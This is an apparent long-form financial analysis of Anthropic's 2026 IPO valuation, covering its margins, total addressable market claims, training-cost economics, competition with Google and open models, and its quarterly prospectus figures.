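| Frontier models | Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year | That margin excludes training |
| Applications | Cursor's sales grew from an annual rate of $100 million to $3 billion in 17 months | Reported gross margins are negative |

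These figures support the sceptics' view of chips but not yet their view of applications, where companies spend more on serving customers than the customers pay. Cheaper models would reduce that cost, but competitors could buy the same models, so an application company would keep the saving only if it had another advantage, such as data or a product that customers don't want to give up.

Evans compares models to mobile data. Phone networks also faced a sudden rise in use, and they charged for a technical unit that had little to do with its value to the customer. Traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in twenty years, and the industry now has about $1 trillion of annual revenue and $200 billion of capital spending. Evans observes that its share prices have stayed flat, while companies that built services on top of the networks made the money. In several of the calculations for 2036,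 Anthropic alone needs revenue close to that of the entire mobile industry, so reaching the revenue target would not by itself be enough to support its valuation.

Evans's other comparison, with chipmaking, is more favourable to model companies. The cost of a state-of-the-art chip factory doubled roughly every four years, and the number of manufacturers at the frontier fell from dozens to one, Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC earned $53 billion in its latest full year, which Evans considers modest because Apple alone earned more than twice as much. Shareholders can do very well even if their company captures only a small part of the value it makes possible. Still, the lower estimate of the profit Anthropic needs in 2036 is about $122 billion in today's money, more than twice what TSMC earns with a near-monopoly.

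Having few competitors doesn't guarantee good returns either. Boeing and Airbus build almost all large airliners, but McKinsey found that aircraft and engine makers had among the largest losses in aviation in 2024, after allowing for the cost of capital. Freight forwarders, companies that lease out aircraft, and operators of reservation systems did best.

Aviation also shows that a shortage doesn't necessarily enrich whoever sells to the final customer. Airlines are short of new planes and expect to fill a record 84% of their seats in 2026, yet their margins are falling. Aircraft lease rates have reached record levels, so some of the benefit of the shortage goes to the planes' owners, according to IATA. A shortage of compute likewise lets Anthropic charge more for tokens, but it also lets the owners of chips and data centres charge Anthropic more.

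### Google and the strategy of cheap complements

Google has its own chips and data centres, and its search advertising can pay for training. If serving a unit of work costs $5 and training adds $2, an independent company has to charge an average of $7 to survive. Google could charge $5 for years and treat training as an expense of protecting its search business. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google also planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, and warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting".

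Google can also put Gemini into products that people already use, such as its search engine and office software. This threatens OpenAI more than Anthropic because most people use chatbots lightly, while businesses that buy coding agents are more likely to compare results. In early 2026 ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans thinks that when products seem the same to ordinary users, brand and distribution decide who wins. He describes a common comparison with Netscape, an early web browser that lost its market after Microsoft used its control of Windows to promote its own browser.

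So far Google has raised the price of Gemini rather than use these advantages to sell its best models near cost. It also has reason not to start a price war, because it supplies, resells and partly owns Anthropic and would lose money on that business while gaining customers for its own models.

Other companies benefit directly from cheap models. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. A company that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper. Suppose a customer will pay $100 for a task that needs a model and computing time. If the model company charges $40, at most $60 is left for the computing time. If the model is free, the seller of computing time can charge up to $100, so it may be worth it for that seller to pay to develop a model and then give it away.

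Dubach interprets Meta's free release of its open-weight Llama models as a way to stop another company from gaining control over the AI that Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp need. Meta earns its money from advertising on those services. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Huang may have had other reasons, but Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. Google and OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic didn't, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

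A company will give models away only while its main business gains more from doing so than the models cost, and that can change quickly. Evans noted in July that Meta had abandoned Llama, which left the United States without a leading open model. China dominates open models, but its government was reportedly considering regulating them, and people close to President Trump had discussed doing the same. Restrictions in either country would help companies that sell closed models, at least for a while.

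### Where the airline comparison breaks down

AI models differ in quality far more than the flights most people would consider. Economy passengers on the same route usually arrive at about the same time whichever airline they choose, so they lose little by taking the cheaper seat. A cheaper AI model may fail at the task altogether, for example by breaking a program that a better one would have fixed.

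Airlines do make money from the small differences between them. McKinsey found that low-cost carriers in North America have struggled since 2023, while larger airlines have benefited from premium seats and loyalty schemes. If modest differences in comfort can protect airlines' profits, the larger differences in ability between AI models should protect AI companies' profits for as long as those differences last.

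Demand for AI is also growing much faster than demand for air travel. IATA expects passenger numbers to rise 2.2% in 2027, while Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in one quarter. Rapid growth makes it easier to fill new capacity without cutting prices, although it also attracts more investment.

AI companies are worse off than airlines in another respect. A plane can fly for decades, so an airline that delays buying new ones can keep selling tickets on the old ones. An AI company has to keep paying for training to maintain the difference in quality that keeps its product from being interchangeable with competitors' products, as airline seats are.

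Some airlines also do well despite the industry's poor average. In McKinsey's sample, 36% of airlines earned more than their cost of capital in 2024, and 46% did in 2023. Anthropic could likewise succeed in an industry that disappoints most investors, but its valuation requires a much higher margin than a successful airline earns. Middle Eastern airlines had the highest net margin of any region in 2025, at 9.4%, before the war pushed them into an expected loss. Damodaran's forecast for Anthropic implies an after-tax margin of about 21%.

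## The case that AI will be a much larger business than the cloud

Cloud providers sell tools that people use in their jobs. A company that rents a server still has to pay engineers to program it. An AI agent can do part of the engineers' work, so its maker can compete for the money its customers spend on salaries as well as their technology budgets. Supporters of the highest valuations therefore think AI could become a much larger business than the cloud.

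Technology budgets alone would probably not be enough to support Anthropic's offering price. To justify that price, Anthropic needs $620 billion to $900 billion of revenue in 2036, or about $485 billion to $700 billion in today's money if inflation is 2.5%. AWS's sales and market share imply that the world spends about $700 billion a year on cloud infrastructure, so Anthropic would have to become at least two thirds as large as the whole cloud market is now. Business software is a larger market. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who put spending on it at almost $1.5 trillion a year outside China. Anthropic would still need between a third and a half of that. The world's wage bill is many times larger than either market.

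### The $30 trillion estimate

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, was worth more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that the estimate covers all the work AI models could do, instead of starting from what businesses spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told her that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

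Analysts usually build such a figure one occupation at a time. If a country has 100,000 bookkeepers who each earn $60,000, and AI could do 40% of their tasks, bookkeeping adds $2.4 billion to the total.

World output is about $120 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of it. A $30 trillion market would equal about half of all workers' pay, including farmers, nurses and builders. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* that $30 trillion is also more than twelve times the $2.4 trillion that 191 listed American technology companies took in last year.

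The estimate leaves out the price that AI companies can charge. No employer will pay an AI company the whole wage it saves, because it would then gain nothing by switching. The estimate also leaves out competitors, the cost of checking the AI's work, and the tasks that employers will keep giving to people for legal or personal reasons. These omissions make the estimate too high, but it also omits work that nobody does today because it costs too much, such as a thorough security review of every small program.

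Companies preparing to sell shares have made similar claims before. SpaceX estimated its market at $28.5 trillion this year, and WeWork, which rented out office space, claimed $3 trillion before abandoning its offering in 2019. Uber claimed $6 trillion the same year by counting every journey by private car or public transport. Customers spent about $163 billion through Uber in 2024, according to its annual report. That was 2.7% of the $6 trillion, and Uber's revenue of $44 billion was 0.7%.

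Anthropic needs to turn between 1.6% and 2.3% of its own estimate, in today's money, into revenue. That is two to three times the share that Uber had turned into revenue after five years.

### From wages to revenue

Four numbers connect the wage bill to one company's sales:

revenue = wages for tasks AI can do × share automated × price as a share of the wage saved × company's share of sales

Suppose AI could do work that now costs $30 trillion in wages, and employers automate a quarter of it by 2036, saving $7.5 trillion in wages. If they pay AI companies 20 cents for each dollar saved, the industry takes in $1.5 trillion. A company with 40% of those sales, which was Anthropic's share of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025, would take in $600 billion. That would meet the lower requirement of $485 billion but not the higher one of $700 billion.

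The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other three as they are in the example. All amounts are in today's money.

| Number changed | Low value | Revenue | High value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages for tasks AI can do ($30 trillion) | $15 trillion | $300 billion | $40 trillion | $800 billion |
| Share automated (25%) | 10% | $240 billion | 50% | $1.2 trillion |
| Price as a share of the wage saved (20%) | 5% | $150 billion | 40% | $1.2 trillion |
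| Company's share of sales (40%) | 15% | $225 billion | 60% | $900 billion |

Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. With $20 trillion of wages, 20% automated, a price of 15% and a company share of 30%, revenue is $180 billion. With $35 trillion, 30%, 25% and 50%, it is $1.3 trillion, about seven times as much, though each input seems reasonable by itself.

In the example, Anthropic could reach $600 billion with several strong competitors and with people still doing three quarters of the suitable work, although a price of 20% of wages might be hard to keep. The blogger John Gruber, however, thinks the offering makes sense only if Anthropic alone creates a superintelligence that takes over the world (Gruber 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*). He was responding to a Reuters report that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, expected AI to change the economy more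 than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did.

The economist Daron Acemoglu did a similar calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate AI's effect on productivity. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of American work tasks and that employers would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years. Applying his figures to the world's wages, with the example's price and company share, gives about $230 billion of revenue. His 23% is close to the example's 25%, so nearly all of the difference between the two revenue estimates comes from their assumptions about how much work AI can do.

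Acemoglu's inputs look low now. They came from research done before agents could complete long programming tasks, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. But he tried to count only work worth automating, whereas an addressable market includes everything AI could technically do.

The price is harder to estimate because AI companies charge by the token, regardless of how much the customer saves in wages. In September, Anthropic described a project in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, according to the research firm Sacra. At the list prices of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, that many tokens would cost between $2,100 and $10,500, depending on how many the agents read and how many they wrote. That is 11 to 53 cents for each hour an agent worked.

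An hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a scientist's, since hundreds of agents may follow the same dead end. If it takes twenty agent hours to replace one hour of a researcher who costs $50, those agent hours cost about a fifth of the wage at the higher price, as in the example. If it takes only two, they cost 2% of the wage, and Anthropic's revenue in the example falls to about $60 billion, less than it earns now. Anthropic would then have to charge more per token or sell far more work.

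### SemiAnalysis and the $6 trillion company

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and AI, made one of the most optimistic forecasts before the offering. Its report *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) called it "a base-case possibility" that Anthropic would be the first $6 trillion company if it kept executing well, citing its pricing power, gross margins, business model and profitability. The analysts also thought Anthropic could invest its profits in better models and extend its lead over open-weight competitors and over OpenAI, which they described as unfocused and losing money.

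What a $6 trillion valuation requires depends on when Anthropic reaches it. Buyers at the offering price already need the company to be worth $3.9 trillion in 2036 to earn 10% a year. If it is worth $6 trillion by then, they earn about 15% a year. Under the same two sets of assumptions as before, that would take $960 billion or $1.4 trillion of revenue. In today's money, this revenue is 2.5% to 3.6% of the $30 trillion. Reaching $6 trillion in ten years is therefore an optimistic version of what anyone who accepts the offering price already assumes. Reaching it in five years would earn buyers 32% a year and require much faster growth.

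SemiAnalysis's prediction for the third quarter came true on one measure of profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion, well above the $1 billion in the title. The company lost $567 million when stock-based pay and matched donations are included.

Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, made a similar case in June. He thought Anthropic was already worth $3 trillion and would end the year with annualized revenue "well over $100 billion", as Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation. Its projected Q2 revenue was $10.9B*. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. At that growth rate it would reach about $92 billion by the end of December, less than Baker expected.

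### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's prospectus gives another reason to expect a very large business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the company's core plan as "closing the loop", in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this.

Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a competitor, and its models let it do research one and a half times as fast. After a year it has made eighteen months of progress at the old speed while the competitor has made twelve, so its lead has grown to ten months. Better models could automate more tasks, sell at a higher price and take a larger share of sales. Revenue depends on these three multiplied together, so a 20% improvement in each would raise it by 73%.

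If research at OpenAI and Google speeds up just as much, the lead doesn't grow. Automated research would still improve AI and enlarge the whole market, but each company would have to pay for it just to keep up with the others. The prospectus's warning fits this possibility as well as it fits a growing lead, because a company that must automate research to survive can't count on earning extra profit from it.

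Research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. If AI agents make researchers ten times as productive but the number of chips stays the same, the researchers will spend more of their time waiting for chips. Better chips would help, and Anthropic's 15-person chip team already uses Claude for engineering and design, according to a report by The Information that Sacra cites. The report did not measure how much time this saves.

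AI could also make the whole economy grow faster, which would increase the wage bill that the estimate starts from. Anthropic says in its letter to investors that AI could "greatly increase economic growth rates". If world output grew 5% a year instead of 3% for ten years, it would end up about 21% larger, and so would revenue if the other numbers stayed the same. Raising the price from 20% to 25% of the wage would have a larger effect, increasing revenue by 25%.

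### Who keeps the savings

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared productivity gains in American business from 1948 to 2001 with company profits above a normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators at first captured about 7% of an innovation's value, and that competition then eroded about a fifth of the remaining extra profit each year. Over the whole period, they kept about 2.2% of the value. Customers received nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

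The example above assumes that AI companies do fairly well by this standard. They charge 20 cents for each dollar of wages saved and keep 5 cents of that as profit. The other 15 cents pay for compute and staff, so the technology creates 85 cents of value and the companies keep about 6% of it, close to the share Nordhaus found for new innovations. If they kept only 2.2%, Anthropic's profit would be about $56 billion in today's money instead of $150 billion, and it needs at least $122 billion.

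Nordhaus measured the average share of an innovation's value that companies keep across the economy, including many small improvements that competitors could copy immediately. Drug companies with patents keep much more, and frontier models are expensive to train, which makes them harder to copy. He also left out the normal return on capital, which would be a large part of Anthropic's profit if it owned many data centres. But because AI models go out of date quickly, a company can keep earning the higher share until 2036 only if each new model is a real innovation.

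Competition between AI companies can also stop the price of AI from depending on the wage of the worker it replaces. An employer choosing between a $100 worker and an AI model might pay $50 for the model. If two equally good models are available, the employer may pay $5, however much the worker earned. Once AI has taken over a task, employers no longer pay the wages counted in the original estimate, so AI companies can't charge a share of them. Workers competing with AI may also accept lower pay, which would make the remaining jobs less profitable to automate.

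The best reply is that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Suppose a company buys ten market studies a year at $1,000 each, and AI cuts the price to $100. If it now buys 150, its spending rises from $10,000 to $15,000. If it buys only 50, spending falls to $5,000. So far Anthropic's customers have spent more in total despite lower prices. The amended prospectus estimates that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Customers may have used more because prices fell, because the models improved, or because they were going to expand anyway.

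Governments could also reduce the savings. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. If AI replaces many workers, governments will lose tax revenue and have a strong reason to close that gap. They could also require a licensed person to approve legal or medical work, which would preserve some jobs and lower the share of tasks that employers can automate.

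A moderate tax would not necessarily stop automation. If a $20 agent replaces $100 of wages, a $30 tax still leaves the employer $50 better off. But the tax would reduce the most an AI company could charge from just under $100 to just under $70. Rules that slow automation would also hurt shareholders, since a five-year delay raises the revenue Anthropic needs by 61%.

American officials have already shown they can interrupt AI companies' sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's best models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic suspended both worldwide because it couldn't immediately check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after the company agreed to more safeguards. The controls concerned security, and no comparable restriction on replacing workers has yet affected AI companies' sales.

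### What customers are spending

Demand for AI has grown very fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times what it was a year earlier. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. These customers supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

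Most of the growth came from existing customers. The company's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Businesses don't usually increase spending that much on something they find useless, but retention doesn't measure what they gained. A customer that gives every employee unlimited access raises the figure whether or not the work improves.

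Some companies did almost exactly that during what Buntz describes as a brief fashion for "tokenmaxxing", when businesses encouraged heavy token use and did little to control the cost. Uber, Microsoft and others then decided the spending was unsustainable and introduced caps. Along with the reasons Damodaran gave, the caps may help explain why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Buntz gives no figures for them, so their effect on sales is unknown.

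A customer who caps spending rather than cancels has decided that the last part of it was not worth the price, but keeps paying for the rest. Total sales also kept growing after the caps. Still, revenue from the middle of 2026 includes an unknown amount that customers regretted spending. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by usage (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*), so those customers can cut back immediately. Anthropic itself expects growth to slow, possibly by a lot (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

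Studies of the returns on business AI spending give a mixed picture, and most describe older tools:

| Study | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), *Generative AI at Work* | Records of about 5,200 customer-support workers | An AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% |
| Challapally and colleagues (2025), *The GenAI Divide* | Interviews, a survey and a review of public AI projects | 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return |
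| Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations | Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, with almost no effect on pay or hours |

The customer-support result covers only one kind of job, but it is the most reliable evidence of a benefit because the company introduced the assistant gradually, which let the researchers compare workers with and without it. The 95% figure is much weaker, because it came from a small sample and a project can save time without producing a return that managers have measured. The Danish study is large and careful, but its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used chatbots for short questions. None of the three establishes whether today's agents are worth what businesses pay for them.

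More recent success stories tend to come from companies that sell AI. PwC, a consulting firm that builds Claude into the services it sells, reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. That could be very valuable, but a faster process doesn't show how much money the client saved.

Large companies still spend so little on AI that it escapes close scrutiny. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Optimists see enormous room for growth in that small share, but it also means that a company can pay for Claude for years without proving that it helps. The Fortune 500 take in about $20 trillion a year, so if they all spent 1% of their revenue on Claude, Anthropic would receive $200 billion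 a year. That is less than half of the lower requirement, and at that level of spending finance departments will want evidence that Claude helps.

New customers can't supply all the growth either. Ramp, a business payments company, found in July that 43.5% of eligible businesses in its data already paid for Anthropic's products, and that adoption was slowing. Even if every business in a group like that became a customer, the number of customers would only grow to 2.3 times its current level. Anthropic's revenue has to rise at least ninefold by 2036, or about sevenfold after inflation, so the average customer would have to spend roughly three times as much as today, adjusted for inflation.

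Savings as large as those in the example would eventually show up in national productivity figures. Automating $7.5 trillion of work for $1.5 trillion would free up about 5% of world output, if the people affected found equally productive work. Over ten years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over the whole decade.

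Anthropic could still justify its offering price if customers cut their wasteful spending on AI, but it would have to grow faster. If 30% of its revenue came from experiments that customers later abandoned, its annualized sales would fall from $68 billion to about $48 billion. It would then need to grow 29% to 34% a year for ten years, instead of 25% to 29%.

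## Whether AI sales cover the cost of training the next model

Growing demand for AI supports today's valuations only if enough money is left after the companies pay for training. Amodei claims that each model already earns back its own cost, and that AI companies lose money because they are also paying to train a successor that costs several times as much. If he is right, the companies will become profitable once training budgets grow more slowly. Sceptics doubt that the models earn back their cost, and think that a company that slows its training will soon have models no better than its competitors'.

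### Amodei's example, year by year

Amodei explained the claim to Collison with a simplified example, which Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes at length. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. Each later model costs ten times as much to train as the one before and again earns twice its training cost. The last two rows of the table extend the example by a year.

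| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026, if training costs rise tenfold again | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |
| 2026, if training costs stay the same | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

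Every model in the table makes money, yet the company's losses grow until training costs level off. The result for any year depends on two numbers:

company's result = last year's training cost × (revenue per dollar of training − growth in training cost)

If each dollar spent on training brings in $2 of revenue the following year, the company makes a profit only if training costs less than double each year. Amodei told Patel that compute was growing about threefold a year. If training costs grew at that rate, the company would lose a dollar for every dollar it had spent on training the year before.

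The example leaves out the cost of serving customers, which Amodei said didn't change the basic picture. Including that cost does make the profit much more fragile, though. The next table assumes that training costs have levelled off at $10 billion per model and that serving customers costs 30% of revenue.

| Case | Revenue from the model | Profit before serving costs | Profit after serving costs |
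|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $20 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Model earns 1.5 times its training cost | $15 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Model sells for six months instead of a year | $10 billion | $0 | −$3 billion |

A company whose models sell for only six months also has to train two a year, so in the last case it would lose $6 billion annually.

Amodei described two ways the growth in training costs could end. Companies may reach a point where they can't make the models any larger, which would leave "a large, very profitable business". Or the models may stop getting better, and the company will have paid for one very expensive model that earns nothing extra. In the example, the company could waste $100 billion and go back to selling the $10 billion model. Dubach's main objection is that free alternatives could catch up with a model before it has earned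 twice its cost. He also doubts that customers will keep paying ten times as much for each new generation.

Investors accept growing losses in other industries too. Lee (2026), in *How to think about AI company finances*, imagines a coffee chain whose shops each lose money for about a year before becoming profitable. If the owner keeps opening shops, the chain can lose $14,500 a month while its oldest shop earns $6,500. Lee contrasts this with MoviePass, which sold cheap cinema subscriptions. In the first half of 2018, it collected $121 million from subscribers and spent $313 million on their tickets, so growth increased its losses.

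AI companies resemble the coffee chain more than MoviePass, but a new model takes most of its predecessor's customers, while a coffee chain's old shops stay open when it adds new ones. *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old.

### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Epoch AI's Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested Amodei's claim on OpenAI's GPT-5. They could not separate GPT-5's sales from those of OpenAI's other products, so they counted everything OpenAI sold between August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5, and December 11, when it released GPT-5.2. They estimated revenue from reports of OpenAI's monthly sales, and inference costs from reports of its spending over the whole year.

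| Item | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue over four months | $6 billion |
| Inference, including free users | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research in the four months before the launch | $5 billion |

The first version of the study, in January, put the gross margin at close to 50%. In March, Epoch raised its estimate of inference costs after receiving new information, which lowered the estimated margin to about 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. Epoch also lowered its estimate of marketing costs, which had included compute for free users. OpenAI roughly broke even on its running costs, excluding research and the roughly 20% of revenue it paid Microsoft under a separate agreement.

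GPT-5 earned $2 billion in gross profit in the four months before GPT-5.2 came out, which did not cover the $5 billion spent on research. At that rate, it would have needed ten months to earn back the money. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Including GPT-5.2 and its sales to the end of February still leaves a shortfall, with gross profit of about $4 billion and research costs of more than $7 billion.

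The research figure depends on which work Epoch counts. Epoch counted research from April 2025, when OpenAI released an earlier model called o3, so it left out older research that GPT-5 relied on. But some of OpenAI's spending between April and August will also help its later models.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, but OpenAI's audited accounts show $19.2 billion, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). If the share spent before GPT-5's launch was the same as in Epoch's estimate, the research before launch cost about $6.7 billion, more than three times the gross profit.

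Sevilla and colleagues still think AI companies could well become profitable. A model that loses money can attract customers and investors for the next one, and they note that Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. OpenAI's operating losses for 2024 and 2025 alone totaled almost $30 billion.

### Whether old models could pay their way

Some defenders of the industry claim only that AI companies sell tokens for more than they cost to produce, so existing models would stay in use even if investors stopped funding new ones. Companies that host open-weight models have little reason to sell at a loss, yet they charge much less than frontier companies do. That price difference overstates frontier companies' margins, because their models are probably larger and cost more to run. But Epoch's estimate of a 30% margin supports the claim that tokens sell for more than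 they cost to produce.

A company with a 50% gross margin can pay for all its compute from sales only if research uses no more than half of it, and rapid growth can push research well above half. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute this year and will have 300 next year, half of them for customers. To use as much compute developing next year's model as it will use serving it, the company would need 150 units for research this year, which is more than it has. Investors have to pay for what sales don't cover as long as compute keeps growing that fast.

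The modest claim is a good reason to expect AI to survive a financial crisis, but it gives little support to the valuations. If no company could afford to train a better model, competitors would eventually match the existing ones and sell access near cost. Customers would still have useful AI, but investors who had bought Anthropic shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation would probably lose most of their money.

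### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's 2026 results fit Amodei's claim much better than GPT-5's do. The first-quarter figures in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
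| Revenue-to-compute ratio | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Adjusted operating result | −$0.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Operating result | — | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The half-year compute bill of $8.9 billion comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the third-quarter figures come from 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the amended prospectus.

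The revenue-to-compute ratio, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency, divides sales by all spending on compute, including training. A ratio above one means that sales cover the compute for both current customers and future models. The ratio was about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic was then earning an operating profit while paying for its next models. The company in Amodei's example can't do that until growth in its training costs slows.

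It managed this even though serving customers took less than a third of its compute in the first half, by one estimate (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of the rest went to research. SemiAnalysis calculated a gross margin of 85% on inference and estimated that each megawatt of inference capacity brought in more than $60 million a year, up from about $16 million the year before (许, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*).

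A rough version of Epoch's test gives the opposite result for Anthropic. The SemiAnalysis analysts said about 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. That is about $13.6 billion, which leaves $11.5 billion after serving costs at an 85% margin, or $9.5 billion at 70%. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year, including the compute that served customers, was $8.9 billion. The new models therefore seem to have earned back roughly the cost of the compute used to develop them in one quarter, though not necessarily the researchers' pay.

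Anthropic's third quarter was less encouraging. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or only $1.26 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute. Adjusted profit rose by just $0.2 billion, which was 4% of the extra revenue, compared with 42% in the second quarter. In late October, a week before Anthropic published its full third-quarter results, Joey Brookhart of SemiAnalysis had praised a figure of about 40% as equal to the best business models in the world.

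Anthropic blames expensive short-term compute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company spent $5 billion on it in the quarter and says it costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If it costs 50% more, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the adjusted margin would have been about 24% instead of 15%. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic may have to rent chips at high prices again to keep up with its competitors. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) attributes the problem partly to timing, since customers can arrive before the cheaper capacity does.

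Anthropic also took in more cash than it spent in the first half. Its operations produced $3.9 billion, and it spent $0.5 billion on equipment. That cash flow was more than twice its adjusted operating profit, and the difference probably includes interest on its cash and advance payments from customers.

### Why published figures for Anthropic disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from early estimates. Anthropic had told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Futurum Group, and it exceeded both. In October, Mowshowitz discussed an early report of third-quarter results that gave revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%. The amended prospectus raised these figures to $17.0 billion and 15%.

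Damodaran's figure of a little over $8 billion for Anthropic's operating loss in the first half is harder to explain. Anthropic earned almost $1 billion in the second quarter, so it would have had to lose about $9 billion in the first, when its adjusted loss was only $0.6 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the operating loss for all of 2025 was also more than $8 billion. Either the first quarter included very large costs that the adjusted result leaves out, or the $8 billion figure is for 2025.

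Margins differ because analysts subtract different costs. SemiAnalysis's 85% margin doesn't subtract research, whereas its 41% "compute margin" subtracts all compute. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%, but subtracting all compute actually left 52% of sales that quarter and 42% in the third. If PitchBook's gross margin counts research compute as a cost, Anthropic's 42% is near the bottom of the 40% to 50% range that PitchBook thought the company's May valuation required.

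Anthropic's net loss in the first half was $80.7 billion, nearly five times its revenue. Most of that loss is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for shares currently worth $100. If the share price doubles, the company owes the investor shares worth $200. Under accounting rules, the company records the extra $100 as a loss, even though it pays out no cash.

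The same thing happened in the third quarter, when changes in the value of notes and similar instruments accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. New shares from the notes reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company, but an investor who uses the fully diluted share count has already allowed for that. The charge is almost no help in judging whether AI sales cover AI costs.

### Share-based pay

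Anthropic's adjusted third-quarter profit of $2.5 billion excludes $1.07 billion of share-based pay and $1.96 billion in donations to match those of its employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Subtracting both gives the $0.6 billion operating loss.

Share-based pay is a cost even though no cash leaves the company. If Anthropic gives an engineer $300,000 in new shares instead of cash, its other shareholders own slightly less of its future profit. Matched donations also cost shareholders money, but Anthropic could stop matching them without losing the staff who build its models. Subtracting share-based pay but not the donations gives a third-quarter operating margin of about 8%, which is probably the best single estimate of what the business currently earns.

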